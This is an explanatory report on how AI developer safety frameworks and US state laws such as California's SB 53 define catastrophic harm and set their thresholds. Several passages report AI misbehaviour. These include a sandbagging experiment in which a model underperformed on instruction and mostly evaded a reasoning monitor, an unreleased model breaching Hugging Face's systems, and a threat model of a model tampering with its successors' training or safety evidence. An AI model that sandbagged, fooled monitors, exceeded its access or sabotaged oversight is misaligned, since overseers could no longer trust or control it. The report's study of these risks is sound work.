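# How AI safety frameworks and laws define catastrophic harm, and what falls below the threshold

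## What a definition of catastrophic harm does in a safety framework

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tracks, how it tests its models for them, and what safeguards it will apply. Most developers that have published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose models. The idea dates to 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic published one that September, and OpenAI followed with its own framework in December.

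The practice spread after May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit of governments in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish frameworks with thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they could adequately reduce it. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds and express them as model capabilities, estimates of risk or in other terms. The promises had no legal force. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They add that most AI risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

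Anyone who writes a safety framework has to decide how bad an outcome must be for the framework to cover it. Developers call such an outcome "severe harm", "catastrophic risk" or something similar, and they tend to define the term briefly. OpenAI defines its term in a footnote on the first page of its framework. Much of the framework depends on that footnote, though less than one might expect.

### From the definition to the safeguards

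OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a convenient example because the company writes out each step from harm to safeguard. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, still appears to be the published text in December 2026. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company needed an approach that goes beyond the current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI had begun rewriting it.

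In a footnote, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It adds that its other safety work also covers smaller harms, and that it deliberately set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

The definition first helps determine which areas of AI capability a framework covers. OpenAI makes an area a "Tracked Category" if it meets five conditions: there is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, tests can measure the capability, the harm would reach the defined size, the same people could not already cause it with older tools at the same scale and cost, and the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. For each Tracked Category, OpenAI runs tests before each covered release and prepares safeguards. Version 2 of its framework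 has three: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI removed persuasion, a category in the first version, because its risks did not fit the criteria, and now deals with political manipulation through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

For each category that passes, OpenAI writes a threat model that describes who might cause severe harm, how they might do it, and what obstacles they now face. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the Astra model on 3 September, contains a public summary of the biology threat model. The lower of its two levels concerns a novice who wants to make a known pathogen. OpenAI hypothesizes that this person is held back by a lack of laboratory skill, especially the tacit kind that people learn at the bench and rarely write down. The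 upper level concerns an expert who wants to design a new pathogen, and the obstacles are creative ideas and biological design.

If lack of skill is what stops novices, a capability threshold can be set at the point where a model makes up for it. OpenAI accordingly sets its "High" threshold in biology at a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Novice" means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help counts only if it goes beyond what the same person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The "Critical" threshold is a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment.

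Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a novice make a weapon, so OpenAI uses substitutes. For Astra, it ran four tests of laboratory knowledge and set an "indicative threshold" for each, a score that suggests High capability. One test has 322 questions about virology experiments that went wrong. Human virologists average 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored about 56%. On another test, which asks for repairs to faulty lab protocols, the expert baseline was 54% and Astra scored 41%. Astra passed the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, while noting that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. Astra did not cross the threshold on any of the four current tests for the Critical level.

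Once a model counts as High in biology, OpenAI must protect it with security controls that meet a set standard, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it to outsiders. Staff write a report listing the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, and how well each safeguard works. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, with oversight from a board committee.

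OpenAI based its safeguards for Astra on a threat model in which a novice would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. It therefore worries more about persistent misuse than about a single bad answer. It trains the model to refuse, runs monitors that block dangerous exchanges, and bans accounts. In OpenAI's own tests of the refusal layer, Astra scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe responses to the most severe biology prompts, compared with 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

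No test score derives from the figure of thousands of deaths, and OpenAI publishes no calculation that leads from "thousands" to "a novice with a known pathogen". A second OpenAI document gives a rough check on how much the figure matters. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, sets the bar at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. That death toll is dozens of times lower, yet the document's middle tier for biology repeats the High threshold almost word for word, so the lower bar did not change the capability threshold.

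The list of categories did change. The governance framework includes harmful manipulation, which is closely related to the persuasion risks that OpenAI had dropped in 2025. The lower threshold may not be the reason, since the European code of practice that the framework is meant to satisfy lists manipulation as a risk to assess. Still, the comparison suggests that a definition of harm matters most in determining which risks get a threat model. Once a risk is included, the details of its threat model matter more than the number of deaths in the definition.

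### Thresholds of severity, capability and risk

The word "threshold" has three meanings here that are easy to confuse. A severity threshold is an amount of harm, in deaths, injuries or money, above which a harm counts as severe or catastrophic. OpenAI's "thousands of people" is an example. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to give novices meaningful help, at which the developer has promised stronger safeguards. A risk threshold combines the size of a harm with its likelihood. For example, a developer might promise to keep the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people below one in ten thousand.

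Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, was the first product OpenAI had classed as "high" for biological risk. The classification described the model's capability and did not mean that OpenAI expected thousands of deaths or had estimated their probability. A model can cross the High threshold and never contribute to an attack, because its safeguards work or because nobody tries to use it for one.

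OpenAI has not published a numerical risk threshold. In the governance framework, OpenAI says it weighs the "scale and probability of harm" that remains after safeguards, but it names no acceptable level. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the Safety Advisory Group judges what is sufficient. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praises the clearer structure of version 2 but objects that the parts on safeguards don't state the level of assurance OpenAI requires, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". That seems a fair reading of the public text. OpenAI does say that it sets an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so it may well have firmer numbers internally, but outsiders can't tell how much risk those numbers leave.

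### What a model could do, and what has happened

Most duties in a safety framework begin when a developer learns what a model could do, even if nobody has been harmed. Duties to report incidents instead begin when an event occurs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to deal with one case of each within a few weeks.

OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model because of what the model might be able to do. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Although Astra had not attacked anyone, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor everything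 it did as an agent, including in training. OpenAI later confirmed the Critical rating and released the model with stronger safeguards. In 2025, the company had written that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update.

In the other case, a different unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Under OpenAI's governance framework, staff detect a possible incident, judge its severity, look for the cause, and then check whether the law requires the company to report it. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state.

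The argument for acting on capability is strong in biology. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it would not be acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological attack occurs before deciding how much protection is enough. Because an epidemic cannot be undone, a rule that took effect only after the first mass-casualty attack would come too late for the victims of that attack, and perhaps for many others.

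A developer gives up certainty because it has to act on a forecast. OpenAI concedes that its biology assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about the path to a weapon and cannot definitively predict misuse. It has tended to be cautious when in doubt. In the safety report for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on the High safeguards anyway.

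Such caution helps less when test results are wrong than when they are ambiguous. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. OpenAI tested a version of this problem by instructing Astra to underperform deliberately. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch the model if it tried to underperform covertly. The experiment is not evidence that the model does this without being told to, but a capability threshold depends on accurate measurement, and a model can affect its own test results.

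The two sorts of duty overlap when a real event gives a company reason to revisit a forecast. For example, OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working, and investigations of past incidents can inform its risk assessments. Such an event does not count toward the thousands of deaths in the definition, because applying a capability threshold does not involve counting deaths. A model could play a part in ten thousand petty frauds and come no closer to the High threshold in biology. Under a law that applies to events, however, someone does have to add up the harm, and the wording of the definition determines which harms count.

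### What a definition has to settle

A definition of catastrophic harm has to settle how much harm qualifies. That means choosing both a measure and an amount, since deaths, injuries and dollars can't be converted into one another without further assumptions.

A definition can also specify whether harms must come from a single event to be counted together. OpenAI's footnote on severe harm mentions no event or period. Read literally, it leaves open whether two thousand deaths in one attack are treated the same as two thousand deaths in separate accidents. OpenAI's governance framework resolves this by adding the words "arising from a single incident".

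Cause is harder to define. An AI model may carry out an attack itself, give an attacker something essential they lacked, or only save them a few hours of research. OpenAI's test in the governance framework is whether the model will "materially contribute" to the harm, and people can disagree about what counts as material.

A definition also needs a baseline, because some of the harm would have happened without AI. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, so an outcome does not qualify if the same people could have achieved it with those tools at the same scale and cost.

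The last factor is speed. OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm would be felt immediately or could not feasibly be remedied. This excludes a harm that builds up over ten years and could in principle be remedied, however large it grows.

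## The amounts of harm named in company frameworks

In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic described catastrophe in nearly the same way. Both cited hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic also cited thousands of deaths. OpenAI has since added a figure for deaths. Anthropic has dropped its figures and now uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the term.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was required to specify an amount of harm. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and identifies capability thresholds as one element the frameworks share. Developers that use such thresholds can still disagree about how many deaths make a risk severe. OpenAI and Anthropic both published their first frameworks in 2023, and their definitions have since moved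 in opposite directions.

### OpenAI puts a number on deaths

OpenAI first defined catastrophic risk in a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023. It counted a risk as catastrophic if it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or if "many individuals" could die or suffer severe harm. This included existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival.

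OpenAI's framework specified the harm in dollars but not the number of people harmed, and "many individuals" could mean forty or forty thousand. The dollar figure suggests that OpenAI had a large number in mind, but readers had to guess how large.

In the rest of the beta framework, OpenAI graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical, levels it called speculative. It gave a reason for each level, but few of the reasons included an amount of harm. In one that did, OpenAI wrote that a new pathogen as dangerous as those in the top category of the CDC, the US public health agency, could cause "millions of deaths". For persuasion, OpenAI wrote that a "high" model could change the results of elections and a "critical" one could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Those harms are serious, but they seem hard to express in deaths or dollars.

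OpenAI kept the footnote for sixteen months, until it released version 2 in April 2025. This was the first change to the framework since its launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI replaced "many individuals" with "thousands of people" and kept the dollar figure. The phrase "severe harm", which described what happened to each victim in the 2023 definition, became the name for the whole outcome, and the victims now suffer death or "grave injury". The definition no longer mentions existential risk, although anything that threatened humanity's survival would pass a threshold of thousands of deaths.

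It isn't clear whether version 2 narrowed OpenAI's framework by specifying thousands. OpenAI may have always meant thousands and only made that explicit. But if some staff had read "many" as a few hundred, version 2 removed disasters of that size from the framework's scope.

OpenAI does not explain why it set its threshold at thousands of deaths. Its stated reason for a high threshold is that the worst risks should get attention in proportion to their size. That makes sense, since a company that tracks every possible harm with equal care will not track any of them very well, but the same reasoning would support a threshold of five hundred deaths or a million.

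The figure is also only a minimum. OpenAI separates the High and Critical levels by the type of risk a model creates, rather than by the number of deaths. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. For biology, OpenAI still describes the Critical danger as "millions of deaths", roughly a thousand times the minimum. For AI self-improvement, it gives no amount. It is concerned that research could speed up until the company's oversight could no longer keep pace, and whether that would lead to thousands of deaths is a matter of judgment.

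This is still OpenAI's own definition, although the company now uses one with a much lower threshold for legal purposes. When OpenAI published its governance framework in May 2026, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

### Anthropic takes its numbers out

Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* on 19 September 2023, three months before OpenAI's beta. The policy defined catastrophic risk as "large-scale devastation" that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a footnote added that some catastrophes could be much worse. The policy excluded broad social processes in which AI plays an indirect part, though Anthropic considered them important.

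The words "for example" indicate that Anthropic was showing the scale it had in mind, so an attack that killed 900 people would not automatically have fallen outside the policy. Unlike OpenAI's later definition, Anthropic's examples counted only deaths. A chemical release that permanently injured three thousand people and killed nobody would meet OpenAI's current threshold, but whether it met Anthropic's in 2023 was open to argument.

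Much of the 2023 policy depended on this definition, because Anthropic sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" according to their potential for catastrophe:

- Level 1 was for models that obviously posed no such risk, such as a chess program.
- Level 2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that were still too unreliable to be much use to an attacker.
- Level 3 included models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

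Anthropic promised not to deploy a Level 3 model until thorough adversarial testing had found no risk of catastrophe. The first page of its framework described catastrophe in terms of thousands of deaths.

The figures later disappeared from the policy. In the opening of the October 2024 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of "catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but gave no amount. The glossary in version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), has twelve terms, including "FLOP", a unit of computation, but not "catastrophic harm". Anthropic's changelog describes eleven notable changes made in October 2024, none of them about the meaning of catastrophe.

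In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic set its first weapons threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It did not say how deadly those weapons had to be. In a footnote, it said that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold and that it kept a confidential list of worrying capabilities, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. Staff may therefore have had a working standard that was not published. There are good reasons to keep such a list secret, but it is harder to think of a security reason for withholding a number of deaths.

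Anthropic restored a definition in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. In a footnote to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company applies "catastrophic risk" to the worst harms that advanced AI might cause, and gives existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Anthropic writes that it uses the term in its plain meaning and has not adopted any statute's definition. It addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53 in separate documents. The same footnote is in version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the version in force in December.

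Anthropic's two examples describe much greater harm than the ordinary meaning of "catastrophic" requires. Most people would call an earthquake that kills three hundred people a catastrophe, but it does not threaten humanity's existence or destabilize global systems.

Anthropic's list of threats suggests that its working threshold lies in between. The first threat in version 3.4 is a person with a background such as an undergraduate science degree who uses AI to make a known chemical or biological weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A known pathogen might conceivably start a pandemic. A known chemical weapon in the hands of a small group could kill a great many people, but it would be very unlikely to destabilize the world. Anthropic would have little reason to include chemical weapons if it applied its footnote strictly, so it presumably applies a lower threshold, though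 an outsider can't tell how much lower.

The new definition is broader in one respect, because Anthropic has dropped the 2023 requirement that an AI model cause the harm directly. Version 3.4 covers some very indirect routes to harm. It includes, for example, a model used inside an AI company that tampers with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about their safety, and so makes a global catastrophe more likely later.

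### COVID-19 as a measure

Anthropic does use a yardstick for one threat, the development of new chemical and biological weapons. Its measure is a past event.

In version 3.0, Anthropic set the threshold at weapons that could cause damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". The current text refers to events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19", so it covers a weapon that could cause a second COVID-19, which would not have qualified in February.

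Anthropic lowered the amount of harm, which by itself makes the policy stricter, but it probably also raised the capability that a model must have. It's not obvious which change matters more. In February it was enough for a model to give significant help to, for example, a moderately funded team with expert backing. Now the model must be able to replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy a weapon from start to finish without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

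Defining harm by comparison with a past event has some advantages over using a number. COVID-19 killed millions of people, shut down much of the world economy and closed schools, and a comparison with it covers all of this without converting deaths into dollars. Most readers also have a sense of how bad it was. But confirmed deaths and estimates of excess deaths differ by many millions, and Anthropic does not say which consequences have to be comparable. A pathogen that killed as many people in a single region, with little effect on the world economy, would be hard to classify.

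Still, the comparison to COVID-19 clearly excludes an attack that kills five thousand people. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have much the same disaster in mind when they write about new pathogens, since OpenAI expects "millions of deaths" from the weapons at its Critical level. Their definitions differ mainly in how they treat smaller disasters, from a few hundred deaths to perhaps a few hundred thousand.

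| Framework | Term | Harm to people | Economic harm | Is there a number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0, September 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, as examples |
| OpenAI, beta, December 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Severe harm or death of "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | For money only |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 (current) | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes |
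| Anthropic, version 3.0, February 2026 | Catastrophic risk | "Plain meaning"; for new weapons, far beyond COVID-19 | No separate amount | No |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 (current) | Catastrophic risk | "Plain meaning"; for new weapons, comparable to COVID-19 or worse | No separate amount | No |

### What an outsider can check

Suppose security researchers describe a cyberattack on hospitals that a new model would make possible, and estimate that it would kill five thousand people. That is enough deaths to count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework. If OpenAI had no threat model for the attack, the researchers could ask why, and the company would have to give a reason other than the size of the harm, such as that the attack is implausible or that it fails one of the other criteria for tracking.

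Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks. The company might consider them not severe enough, or severe but less urgent than the threats it lists. If it said that a cyberattack that killed five thousand people would not destabilize global systems, nobody could use the text to prove it wrong. Anthropic promises to explain in its regular Risk Reports how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess, but it sets those criteria itself and can change them from one report to the next.

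Because its policy names no specific amount of harm, Anthropic keeps the power to decide what counts as catastrophic. The policy assigns this decision to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose duties include making judgment calls about how to interpret it. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but it does not review the substance of Anthropic's decisions.

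Words can also change their meaning while the text stays the same. If Anthropic's staff gradually came to think that only disasters with a million deaths deserved attention, no changelog would record the shift. OpenAI would have to edit its footnote to make the same change, and people would notice.

The best evidence that stating numbers leads to useful scrutiny comes from another part of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.0 had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean either twice as much progress in AI capabilities or twice as much output from each researcher. Within six weeks, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities. It now gives an example in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, making progress ninefold,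 so double the rate would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold progress in a year. In July, Anthropic revised the threshold again to clarify how it applies when AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Critics found the fault because the number was definite enough to criticize, so this is a poor argument for vagueness. It could still be taken as a warning about numbers, since even one that looked precise had to be fixed twice in five months.

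A severity threshold doesn't specify likelihood, and critics of the early frameworks wanted both. *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 paper from the think tank IAPS that compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, argued for thresholds in absolute terms, such as "a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe caused by AI". That is far more exact than anything in either company's framework, but it doesn't specify how much harm counts as a catastrophe. A one in ten thousand chance of a thousand deaths is a very different risk from the same chance of a hundred million deaths.

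Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February as the first under the new policy, has the same gap. It repeats the plain-meaning footnote and rates its four main threats in words. For example, it rates the risk of sabotage by AI models as "very low but not negligible" and that of new chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic concludes that its work passes a cost-benefit test for society, but readers can't repeat the test because the report gives neither the probability nor the size of the harm.

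The report's only quantitative reasoning concerns proportions. Anthropic considers sabotage that makes a global catastrophe 50% more likely. If the original probability is *p* and the harm is *H*, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. Sabotage raises the probability to 1.5*p*, which adds 0.5 × *p* × *H*. Anthropic infers that sabotage is about half as serious as the catastrophe. The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish the absolute amount of harm. With *p* at 1%, sabotage adds 50,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill ten million people, and five million if it would kill a billion.

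Outsiders can still challenge a risk judgment stated in words, even without an agreed number of deaths. METR examined part of the report with access to some unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. But most readers lack METR's access, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the governance research center GovAI, notes that the new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

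### The case for words

Some of the harms that worry developers most are hard to measure in deaths or dollars. Anthropic includes automated research in its framework partly because fast progress in weapons or AI could upset the global balance of power. A small group that used AI to seize control of a government might kill nobody, and a dollar estimate of the damage would be close to meaningless. A framework that counted only deaths and financial losses could leave out such a takeover, but Anthropic's phrase about destabilizing global systems covers it.

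A number can also be less useful than it appears. No test score in OpenAI's framework is derived from the figure "thousands of people", which is also imprecise because it could start at two thousand or five thousand. GovAI argues, about Anthropic's commitments in general, that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. This argument could extend to figures, since publishing a number that staff never use to make decisions gives readers a false impression of rigor.

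These are good reasons to include a general description in a definition, but weaker reasons to leave out numbers, because a definition can contain both. Anthropic's 2023 sentence came close, with a general description and two amounts as examples. If the company added its current language about destabilization to those examples, the definition would cover a bloodless seizure of power and still make clear that five thousand deaths count. Anthropic would lose some freedom to decide cases as they arise, but a public framework is supposed to limit that freedom.

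However, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026, a set of proposals for regulating large developers, recommends that the law define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53, which sets specific amounts of harm (Anthropic, 2026).

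## The amounts of harm named in law

California's SB 53, which Anthropic recommends as a model, covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or that destroy or damage property worth over $1 billion. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that copy most of it. In dollars, the threshold is hundreds of times lower than OpenAI's. Even so, the law covers fewer disasters than the company frameworks in some respects, because the harm must also come about in one of three listed ways.

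### California's definition, piece by piece

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, begins its definition of "catastrophic risk" with "a foreseeable and material risk", so a catastrophic risk can exist before anyone is hurt. The statute's definitions don't explain "foreseeable" or "material", or attach a probability to either. A one in a million chance of 51 deaths is foreseeable in the sense that somebody has thought of it, but the developer, and perhaps eventually a court, would have to judge whether it is material.

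The risk must come from a company's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model". A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Because the list includes development and storage, a model can pose a catastrophic risk before its release, for example if someone could steal it.

The company's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm, which is a looser test than being the main cause. If terrorists had the money, laboratory and intent, and a model supplied the one step they couldn't work out, the model would presumably have contributed materially even though people did most of the work. New York's legislators dropped a stricter test from their earlier text. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, that text required the harm to be a "probable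 consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor".

The threshold for harm to people is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". Deaths and serious injuries count equally and can be added together, so three deaths and 48 serious injuries are enough, but exactly 50 deaths are not. Property damage has a separate threshold, and the law provides no way to combine the two. An attack that killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property would therefore meet neither.

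The law counts only "damage to, or loss of, property" toward the dollar amount, whether the property is tangible or intangible. This could include stolen cryptocurrency, but the law excludes lost equity value, such as a fall in share prices. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses a broader term, "economic damage". If a cyberattack closed a country's ports for a week, most of the cost would be lost business, and lawyers could dispute how much of that is a loss of property.

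All of this harm must arise from "a single incident", so a company can't simply add up separate small ones. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
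- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The weapons clause covers people who use a model to do harm, but the clause on crime and cyberattacks covers only a model that acts more or less alone. Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to imitate a bank's executives and trick its staff into transferring $2 billion. The criminal picks the bank, approves the messages and tells the model what to try next. The loss is twice the threshold, but the crime clause doesn't apply because a human supervised the model. If the criminal had instead set up an AI agent, told it to make money and left it alone for a month, the same theft could qualify.

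The restriction also applies to cyberattacks. If human hackers directed an attack on hospitals and used a model to find security flaws and write the code, the attack would fall outside California's clause on cyberattacks even if it killed five thousand people.

It isn't clear how little supervision counts as "no meaningful" supervision. A person who approves every step is plainly supervising, and a person who names a target and walks away probably isn't. Many real attacks are likely to fall in between, with a person checking in every few hours.

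The clause on evading control is broader, since it doesn't require the model to commit a crime. Applying it to the bank fraud still seems a stretch, even if the criminal tricked the model into ignoring its developer's rules. A prosecutor might argue that the model had evaded the developer's control, but it was the person who did so, and the model did what its user wanted.

The law also excludes three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that is publicly available in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This resembles OpenAI's baseline of tools available in 2021, but California's baseline changes as more information becomes public. Once someone publishes a dangerous protocol online, a model that repeats it no longer creates a catastrophic risk under the law. Another company's chatbot doesn't count as a public source, so developers can't use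 each other's models to qualify for the exclusion. The second is risk from lawful activity of the federal government, so deaths from a lawful military operation don't count, however many there are. The third is risk of harm from a model combined with other software if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. This last exclusion seems to add little, since the definition already requires a material contribution.

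SB 53 lets each company decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, so a company that finds such a risk doesn't have to stop. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. The law's definition of catastrophic risk determines which risks companies have to write about.

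### How fifty replaced a hundred

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have done more. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in 2024, and it concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says SB 1047 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

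In 2025 Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, which was about transparency. The July draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, and the final text lowered it to more than 50. The lower number covers more disasters, but most of the changes to the surrounding wording narrowed what the bill covers.

| | Draft of 8 July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
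| Damage | More than $1 billion, to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion, in damage to or loss of property |
| Harm counted over | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "A single incident" |
| Cyberattacks | Model conducts the attack or assists in it | Model acts with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | "Limited human intervention"; extortion, theft, or any serious or violent felony | No meaningful human oversight; murder, assault, extortion or theft |
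| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |

In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill's backers had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". Business groups, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. The same changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

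The new wording probably excludes more than the lower threshold adds. Halving the threshold adds disasters with 51 to 100 victims, if they have a listed cause. Deleting "or assist in" from the clause on cyberattacks excludes attacks that people direct with a model's help, however many people they kill. Criminals already use AI this way, whereas a fully autonomous attack with more than fifty victims would be new.

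The amounts are also likely to last longer than other parts of the law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply. The definition of catastrophic risk isn't part of this review. The Legislature can amend it at any time, but the review won't prompt it to reconsider whether 50 people and $1 billion are the right amounts, or whether a human-directed cyberattack should count.

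### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had settled the text of SB 53. The June version was much stronger than the final law. It would have banned deploying any model with an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December with amendments that brought it close to SB 53, and Gluck finds that the two laws now define catastrophic risk identically.

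The remaining differences are in how each state applies the definition. New York requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that it occurred, while California allows 15 days. A repeat violation in New York can cost $3 million. New York's regulators can also write rules for carrying out the law, whereas California's can only recommend changes to lawmakers.

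Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, which Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, describes as largely modeled on the other two. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it has the same three exclusions. It also requires independent audits, a requirement that California had removed. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, as in New York. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and large developers must publish frameworks from January 2028.

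A number that California's lawmakers changed during one summer has thus become something of an American standard. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California carries out the law to matter well beyond the state, including how much detail it requires in frameworks and how it sorts through incident reports.

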